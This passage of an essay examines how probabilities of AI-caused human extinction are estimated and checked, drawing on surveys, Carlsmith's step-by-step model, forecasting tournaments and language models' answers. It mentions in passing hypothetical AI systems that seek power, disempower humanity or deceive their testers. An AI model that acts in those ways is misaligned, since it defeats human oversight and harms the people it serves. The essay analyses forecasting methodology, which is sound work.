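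A defender of Savage can say that these people are making a mistake or, more sympathetically, that they have ordinary probabilities and also care how much they know. The blogger Scott Alexander separates the two in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you think is biased if you have no idea which way. Alexander argues that the 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them.

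The difference in knowledge affects how much each probability should change with new evidence. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side nine times in ten, but you don't know which side that is. After a single head, your probability of another head should rise from 50% to 82%, whereas for the fair coin it should stay at 50%. Similarly, two people can both give AI catastrophe a 5% chance when one would revise that figure after next month's news and the other would revise it for almost nothing that could happen. A p(doom) figure alone doesn't show that difference, which Ellsberg's subjects would want to know about before acting.

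### Which past cases resemble it?

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. This set of past cases is called a reference class, and the estimate depends on which one the insurer picks. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry uses the example of its author's probability of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the proportion who reach 80 is different in each of these groups.

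Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that this problem affects every major interpretation of probability, not only those that define it by counting. Someone who reports a degree of belief, and wants evidence to guide it, still has to decide what the event resembles. They can avoid the question by refusing to let any comparison constrain their number, but Hájek then asks why anyone should use that number to guide action.

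The Cosmos Institute asks whether extinction caused by AI would be an example of a new technology going wrong, of a catastrophe that befalls a species, or of an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) list comparisons people have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They find that none is relevant to the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

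Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI risk with asteroid risk. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. An event that no one has ever experienced can therefore have a well-supported probability if a reliable theory connects it to things that happen often. For AI, people have tried to predict when machines will match human abilities from the amount of computation in a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these predictions far weaker than the ones about asteroids, and the predictions don't address loss of control.

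They accept, as Knight did, that lacking a reference class is a matter of degree. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who observed that a Greek exit from the euro in 2015 would have been unprecedented but could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each class would have given a forecaster a starting point. Someone thinking about AI also has starting points, but they are further apart, and there is less reason to prefer any one of them.

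Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem for a system that estimates many individual probabilities at once. The same methods can't determine the right probability for a single case, such as human extinction.

### The charge that p(doom) is "not even wrong"

The Cosmos Institute objects that p(doom) is too remote from evidence for anyone to refute. It considers a probability useful only if evidence can correct it. Had Graunt doubled his figure for child deaths, the parish registers would have exposed the error. An epidemiologist who put the death rate from COVID-19 infections at 10% in early 2020, when it was nearer 1%, would soon have seen hospital data that contradicted that estimate.

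Someone whose p(doom) is 30% can defend that figure however AI turns out. If things go well, they can say they gave that outcome a 70% chance, and if things go badly, they can say they warned of it. Consistency rules out neither 50% nor 95%, so the subjective theory offers no way to decide between people who hold those figures.

One part of this argument would also count against weather forecasts. A forecaster who gives tomorrow a 30% chance of rain can make the same two excuses, but we can check that forecast together with those for other days. The Cosmos Institute recognises this and doesn't object to forecasts of weather, elections or ceasefires. It objects to p(doom) because that forecast isn't part of a series that can be checked in this way.

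Alexander replies that percentages are clearer than words and more useful for planning. Engineers might say that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, but the same phrase describes their chances of reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, and the three are plainly not equally unlikely. Space agencies might want to plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and a percentage lets the engineers tell them which one they mean. If we forbid people to use numbers, they still hold the same opinions but express them less clearly.

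This is a good reason to let people state a p(doom), but it treats the number only as a report of an opinion. To show that a number for a one-off event can be more than that, Alexander turns to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a record of winning contests. Suppose, in Alexander's illustration, that a client asks them whether Joe Biden will be impeached and they answer 17%. That figure would have several properties that 38% would lack:

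- Events to which the group gives 17% happen about 17% of the time.
- Other good forecasters, working separately, would arrive at something close to it.
- It would rise and fall with the news, by amounts that most people would consider reasonable.
- An oil trader who relied on such numbers would make more money over time than one who guessed.

Anyone who objects to calling this a probability can call it a "shmrobability", Alexander suggests, and use it in exactly the same way.

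Few of these properties carry over to p(doom). The second does not, given the 250-fold gap between sceptical and concerned groups that Lohn cites. Nobody can check the first or the last, because there is no series of similar events in which to count successes or add up profits. Alexander's shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans by 2100 was 20%, but the argument from Samotsvety supports the practice of forecasting much better than it supports that figure.

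He treats AI separately, and grants that people should hold probabilities about it more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment. He argues that someone who knew nothing would have to say 50%. Most people think that is much too high, which shows that they do know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. They might as well weigh what they know and give the probability they reach.

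The second half of that argument is stronger than the first. Knowing nothing leads to 50% only if you have already decided that there are two possibilities. Someone who divides the future into extinction, permanent disempowerment, and survival with humans in control of their own affairs would give each a third. A finer division would give extinction even less. No division is neutral, which is the reference-class problem again. But Alexander is right that people have some evidence, so the next question is how much they can learn from it.

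### Can evidence about the steps move the number?

The Cosmos Institute distinguishes "proximate" estimates, such as how often today's safety techniques fail, from the "ultimate" estimate of extinction. It accepts that researchers can test proximate estimates, but sees no model connecting them to the ultimate one. It also groups p(doom) with risk scores that no observation short of the catastrophe could update.

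That goes too far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya divides the path to catastrophe by 2100 into three steps. She gives a 50% chance that someone builds AI capable of overpowering humanity, a 20% chance that such an AI would try, and a 30% chance that people would then fail to stop it. Her p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. If someone builds such a system, the rule for learning requires her to double this to 6%. If she then concludes from tests on very capable systems that the chance of one trying is only 5%, she must lower it to 1.5%. She would contradict herself if she kept her number fixed through these discoveries, even though no catastrophe has occurred.

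Maya's number has changed, but that doesn't show it was wrong. Ben agrees with her about the first step, but he gives the second a 1% chance and the third 6%, for a total of 0.03%. When someone builds the system, his figure also doubles, to 0.06%, and Maya's is still a hundred times higher. To narrow the gap, they need evidence about the steps they disagree on. They may also disagree about what that evidence means, without either of them breaking the rules of probability. If researchers catch a model deceiving its testers, Maya may think this twice as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one, which would raise her original 3% to about 5.8%. Ben may think it equally likely in both worlds and leave his figure unchanged.

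In the COVID-19 example, epidemiologists fed data on hospital admissions into models, then tested their inferences by comparing the models' predictions with actual deaths. Nobody can test the final step from a dangerous AI system to extinction this way, because the only direct evidence would come from a world that had almost reached extinction. If someone's high p(doom) depends on a prediction about earlier steps, such as that models above some level of ability will resist correction, evidence can refute that prediction. The Cosmos Institute recommends this kind of conjecture. A p(doom) that depends on the last step is much harder to refute.

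Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose choosing the intermediate questions systematically. They want clusters of early-warning signs that correlate strongly with the distant outcome but weakly with one another, so that each adds new information. They illustrate the method with signs that experts picked in 2015, largely on hunches, for a scenario in which AI causes large losses of office work by about 2040. They acknowledge that such questions help only if the events are precursors of the danger.

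A probability of catastrophe also depends on how people are assumed to respond to the danger. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that the chance of extinction by asteroid is lower if we include the likelihood that people would deflect the asteroid. The lower figure doesn't mean that people needn't prepare to deflect one, because it assumes they will. With asteroids we can separate the natural danger from the human response. AI exists only because people build it, and companies normally work on controlling their products as they make them, so there is no obvious "do nothing" case. Two people may give different p(doom)s because one assumes a vigorous response and the other doesn't. If governments respond to a high p(doom) with precautions that work, humanity's survival will not show that the original number was too high.

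### Judging the forecaster by other forecasts

If we can't check a forecast, we might check the forecaster's track record. Knight noticed in 1921 that people routinely judge business decisions this way. Since such a decision has no close parallels, they look at how the same manager's decisions turned out in all sorts of other situations. Modern forecasting contests measure forecasters' track records.

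One measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Calibration alone is too easy to achieve, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by saying 20% every day in a place where it rains one day in five. Contests therefore use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If you believe the chance of rain is 30% and say so, your expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If you say 10% or 50% instead, it is 0.25. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability you gave to whatever happened, and higher is better.

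Some forecasters have good records on short-range political questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict AI extinction, partly because the skill may not carry over. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe them.

Their second reason is mathematical. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. It would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better score than G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude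 that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks.

The numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. Each forecaster's score depends heavily on luck, and their luck is independent. If they answered the same questions, as people in a forecasting contest usually do, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and the luck on those questions would cancel out.

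The calculation for the logarithmic score goes as follows. Call G's floor ε, which is 0.01. On a question whose true probability p is below ε, F's average advantage is

p × ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F has no advantage, this comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. Let V be the variance, a measure of spread, of the difference between the two scores on a single question. With N questions, the average difference has a standard deviation of √(V/N). For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the advantage must be 1.645 times this standard deviation, which gives

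N = V × (1.645 / 0.000025)²

When F and G answer different questions, V is 0.5 and N is about 2 billion. (Narayanan and Kapoor were after an order of magnitude and left out the constants.) When they answer the same questions, V is only about 0.000025, and N falls to about 110,000. This uses the bell curve as an approximation. It is slightly optimistic here, because a handful of rare events decides the result, and without it the figure is about 140,000. The same approach gives these results for both scores:

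| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, bell-curve approximation | 110,000 | 80,000 |

Fewer than 110,000 questions would be enough, because only the 1% with true probabilities below 0.01 help reveal the exaggeration. An examiner who could select those in advance would need between 1,100 and 1,400 of them for the logarithmic score. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, the forecaster was either too pessimistic or lucky. If the forecasts were right, the chance that none would happen is about 5%. An examiner can therefore detect inflated estimates of small risks by looking at forecasts of rare events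 separately instead of relying on an overall score.

By the same arithmetic, we would need to check about 3 million of a forecaster's one-in-a-million forecasts to learn whether the events really are that rare. All these counts also assume that skill at forecasting one rare event carries over to another. A person might judge the chances of volcanic eruptions and coups superbly and still have no idea of the chances of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the aliens is therefore a stronger objection to p(doom) than their trillion forecasts.

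They also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone with only a rough range in mind has reason to choose the higher end. In a footnote they say more exactly that the best report is the mean of the range. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the mean is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one. The rules of probability require this of someone with those beliefs, so it would be odd to call it a bias. But a reader who sees only "0.5%" won't know that the forecaster thought one in a million was as likely as 1%.

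### Scoring forecasters against one another

A forecast about 2100 also can't be scored until 2100. To avoid the wait, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly divide forecasters with excellent records into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can then score the predictions within days, even for questions that no one will ever be able to answer.

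Reciprocal scoring works if each forecaster's best way to predict the other team is to think hard about the truth, assuming the others do the same. Karger and colleagues admit that this is only one possible outcome. Forecasters could also collude or all settle on a lazy guess, so the contest's rules have to make those strategies impractical or unattractive. In tests on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

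COVID-19 policies, though, left evidence that both teams could find. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about AI extinction, and if it doesn't, the teams have no reason to converge on the true answer. They may converge on a convenient one, such as an earlier tournament's published median. If both teams shared a mistaken assumption, they could both say 5%, predict each other perfectly and receive full marks even if the right answer were 0.005%. Keynes noticed the same habit among investors, who distrust their own judgment and try to copy the majority. He warned that opinions formed this way can change suddenly and violently because so little supports them.

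Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard" and do not claim that agreement is the same as accuracy. They would trust it only where it has been shown to reduce random variation or bias, or to help predict things that people can observe. They would ask forecasters for both kinds of prediction on every long-range question and check over time how well the two match. They think the gains may be modest and may extend only one to five years ahead. A forecast over that range could warn of a dangerous step in time to respond, but the probability for the whole century would remain as hard to check as before.

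## Where do the probabilities come from, and how stable are they?

Most quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe come from surveys of people who work on AI, calculations that multiply the chances of several steps, and forecasting tournaments. The medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cited come from a survey, and Ord's 10% comes from multiplying the chances of two steps. Nobody can check these figures against past catastrophes, but we can check how much they change with the wording of the question, the people who answer it, or the estimate for a single step.

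### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known survey in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before in one of six leading AI journals and conferences. Of about 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 replied, or 15%. Each person saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

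| What causes the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause can't be more likely than one from AI advances of any kind. Yet its median estimate is 10%, against 5% for the broader question. No researcher contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Chance is not a very good explanation for the gap, even though these are neighbouring answers for people who think in round numbers, because the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

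Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5%. Most respondents may think any catastrophe would come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

Wording had a much larger effect on questions about the pace of progress. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date for every occupation was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years, and they take such effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

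The date for tasks moved 13 years closer in a single year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047, but the medians for catastrophe did not change. This makes sense for someone who thinks the danger is the same whenever such machines arrive, but many people worry about AI because safety research needs time, and an earlier date leaves less of it. Many respondents may also use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". If so, the figure is stable because that opinion is stable, and it isn't a measurement of the risk.

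In AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gave three reasons to doubt that people who write "5%" really mean something like one in a million. Someone who had one in a million in mind but felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as attempts at a tiny number. And people who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave answers similar to, or slightly higher than, those of people who hadn't.

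The survey shows little sign that worried researchers were keener to reply. AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Campaigners didn't produce the 5% median, because it was the same among people who had given the subject little or no thought before. But we still don't know what the 85% who didn't reply think. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who took their first degrees in Asia also replied less often but gave higher medians. These known biases are small and partly cancel, but an unknown one could be larger.

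Even a perfect sample would only give us the opinions of experts in building AI, and Grace and colleagues point out that these experts have no special skill at forecasting. The team ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

The estimates depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer to an adapted version of the first question in the table was between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for people who work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Both groups had chosen to spend time on the subject, so their concern is unsurprising.

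*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so a link between knowledge and concern would not by itself show which causes the other. Some people nonetheless conclude that experts would worry more if they knew more.

### Multiplying the steps

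Ord's 10% combines a roughly 50% chance that people will build AI more intelligent than humanity within the century with a roughly 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 in six steps, giving each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns of the table show the effect of changing each of his first five probabilities by ten percentage points.

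| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that plans and acts with great skill | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
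| They end up disempowering almost everyone | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

Two careful people could easily differ by ten points on any of these questions, and their final answers would then differ by a factor of almost seven. The same exercise with Ord's two numbers gives a range of 4% to 18%. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022.

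People who are gloomy about one step of an estimate are probably gloomy about the next, so their errors are less likely to cancel than unrelated errors, some of which would be too high and others too low. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament who gave AI a higher chance of causing a catastrophe also tended to give higher chances for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that temperament affects the answers.

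It is also hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the campaign into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump won, and titotal suggests that the most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between the stages, because a candidate who survives one has shown strengths that help in the next. If Trump's chance had been 50% at the first stage and 80% at each later one, the product would have been about 16%.

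A similar connection could make a chain of AI estimates too low. If AI turns out to be hard to make safe, it may also be hard to stop once it causes damage. A chain also leaves out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith's, for example, covers AI systems that seek power but not people who use AI to make a weapon.

Other habits push the estimate up. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. Similarly, someone who won't give any step less than a 10% chance can't get below 1% by multiplying two steps, however unlikely the outcome really is.

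The chain does little to restrict the answer, because four adjustable probabilities can produce almost any total. Growiec and Prettner, for example, chose sets of four to illustrate the views of well-known people, from those who think catastrophe very unlikely to those who think it close to certain. They warn readers not to attribute the individual numbers to those people.

A chain does at least show where people disagree, as Maya's and Ben's did. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about values or present facts. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts p(doom) at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Both consider extinction unacceptable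 and agree on what current AI can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence might settle the question of speed within a few years.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's best arguments, bringing them together should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear war and disease, along with 88 superforecasters, who have measured records of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Participants could earn bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and for predicting one another's forecasts, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

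These were the median chances that AI would cause human extinction:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

People usually quote the last column, where the AI experts' figure is eight times as high. For 2030 it is 200 times as high.

The medians also hide enormous disagreement within each group. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The AI experts were closer together on 2100, but their answers for 2030 ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, as a graph in titotal's essay shows. A median of 3% or 0.38% is the middle answer, which most people in the group would not accept as their own.

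Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, over four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other side's views much. They say this would be puzzling if everyone were weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when they can't be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

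Some participants blamed the format. One commented on the announcement that most of their teammates had anonymous usernames and that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had trouble remembering the details. Another wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements properly. Better conversations might have changed more minds, but Koçak and colleagues note that a separate project also produced little agreement after months of structured discussion between small groups of opposing experts.

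The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, versus 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The expert median might have been lower if the institute had recruited people with no previous interest in extinction risk.

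Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower chances of catastrophe. This could support the lower figures, if people who understand their opponents also tend to have good judgment. But superforecasters made up just over half of the tournament's participants, so someone who shared their typical view could predict many of the others' forecasts fairly well just by assuming that they agreed.

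### Percentages or odds?

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, then asked people from the same sample again in a different way. This time, participants first saw ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

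| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate of the chance of AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, when the form was laid out differently. titotal compares 5% with 1 in 30 million, but those are answers to different questions. Multiplied by 8 billion people, a 2% chance is 160 million expected deaths, and 1 in 30 million is about 270. A government that relied on the public's median could therefore treat AI extinction as the most urgent problem or as a smaller one than falls from ladders, depending on how the pollster laid out the form.

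The most likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to stay near a number they have just seen. The examples may have pulled people down towards lottery-like odds, while asking for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 100, so few people would think of typing 0.000003%.

The institute changed the examples and the answer format together, so nobody knows which had more effect. A commenter on the announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). An employee of the institute replied that the size of the overall effect had surprised its staff, and that they expected a smaller effect among experts, who already had opinions, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That sounds right, but an effect a thousand times smaller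 could still change an answer by a factor of 600.

Grace doubts that the effect is general. If comparisons with rare events lowered people's estimates so dramatically, AI researchers who had spent longer on the subject would probably have come across them and should give lower estimates, but their estimates are slightly higher. The institute named better ways of asking about low probabilities as a research goal in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, and its 2025 review of the tournament still listed them among its future work.

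The scatter in p(doom) shows that most of the estimates must be badly wrong, but not whether they are too high or too low, so it isn't evidence that the danger is small. If a dozen surveyors measured the same hill and got heights between 10 metres and 10,000, we should stop trusting the surveyors, but we would have learned nothing about whether the hill is low. A sceptic who dismisses an estimate of 3% because people made it up can't then rely on an estimate of one in a million that other people made up in the same way.

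### Were the better forecasters less worried?

The tournament had 172 questions, and by 2025 the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* measures how much probability each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
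| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. This perhaps makes the experts' 3% chance of extinction slightly more believable than the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the experts did worse on green technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Both results are what we would see if experts generally expect rapid change in their own fields.

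Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The researchers describe this as limited evidence because there were so few questions, many of them about other subjects. For now, we can't use the groups' track records to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not better than extending the trend. Neither rule helps with extinction, because there is no trend to extend and a prediction of no change would be correct until extinction happened.

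A forecaster with an excellent record on AI progress could still be wrong about catastrophe, because progress is only part of the path to it. Certainty about Carlsmith's first step, that AI of the relevant kind is possible to build, would raise his total from 5.1% to 7.9%. Most of the disagreement is about the later steps. More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

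### Asking the machines

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave the first version of the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026, five times each at every available level of reasoning. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

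Agreement among these models is weaker evidence that their answer is right than agreement among 241 people who had worked separately. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the survey itself and many articles about it, and their developers trained them further in similar ways. In 18% of the answers, the explanation referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk makes a similar point, and warns that the models may give their users the impression of a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among people.

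Two of the results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best estimate but a higher upper estimate. More capable models may give higher estimates because they have more information about what they can do, or because they have absorbed more of what worried people write. Kauk suggests testing this by training models without the published estimates and asking them the same questions.

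People also copy one another, as Keynes observed of investors. titotal suggests that one respected thinker's 5% could become the moderate position that everyone else feels safe repeating. Growiec and Prettner report that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The median estimate among the tournament's AI experts was also 3%, but Metaculus users may have seen that figure, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

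### What a bare percentage leaves out

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about extinction, wishes everyone would stop exchanging p(doom)s. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his five objections. One is that most people who give these numbers have never practised expressing their beliefs as calibrated probabilities. Another is that people treat the number as part of their identity, like a star sign, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts behind it. He also thinks forcing a vague intuition into a number can distort it. He has only a rough sense of the odds himself and avoids turning it into a percentage.

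His other two objections would apply even to people with perfect judgment. One is that the same number can come from very different views. Suppose Priya is certain that someone will build AI more capable than humanity, and thinks there is a 10% chance that this will end in catastrophe. Tom thinks there is only a one-in-eight chance that anyone will build it, but an 80% chance of catastrophe if they do. Both have a p(doom) of 10%. Priya would probably spend money on making the technology safer, and Tom on making sure that nobody builds it. If someone does build it, Priya's figure stays at 10% and Tom's rises to 80%.

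Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that a useful figure has to depend on what people do. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes two estimates of the risk of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. We can't tell which of them is more pessimistic, because Williams's figure covers only the case where nobody intervenes. Suppose he thought that regulation was as likely as not and would cut the risk to 10%. His overall figure would then be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%, which is below Irving's 50%. A government deciding whether to regulate would also learn far more from the gap of 60 percentage points between his two conditional figures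 than from the 40%.

The vagueness of "doom" also affects the AI Impacts surveys, which ask about extinction and disempowerment in one question. Grace acknowledges that it is unclear how much the answers reflect literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

A percentage reported as the probability of an event is sometimes the answer to a different question. *Introducing LEAP* describes a regular panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One of the institute's reports gave a 23% chance that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. In November 2025 a reader pointed out that the panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario best matched events, and the institute corrected its wording. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate,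 but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would also have answered 23%.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction. This brings out more of their reasoning, because someone who answers "nothing" and someone who answers "a worldwide ban" have different views of the danger. But commenters on the post asked whose policy he meant, and how far it would have to lower the risk to count as preventing extinction. A policy that leaves a 10% chance of extinction might be enough for one person and unacceptable to another, so people would still need probabilities to explain their answers.

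## How large is the loss, and who counts in it?

Two people who both give AI a 1% chance of killing everyone can still disagree about the expected loss by a factor of more than a million. One counts only the 8 billion people alive today and gets 80 million deaths. The other also counts 10¹⁶ people (10 million billion) who might live in the future, a figure Nick Bostrom used in 2013, and gets 100 trillion lost lives. The gap depends partly on how long humanity would otherwise last, a factual question whose answer nobody can check, and partly on the moral question of whether it is a loss if people are never born.

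### From deaths to dollars

To compare deaths with the cost of a safety programme, an analyst can price them at the value of a statistical life that American agencies use. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that price, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's economic output.

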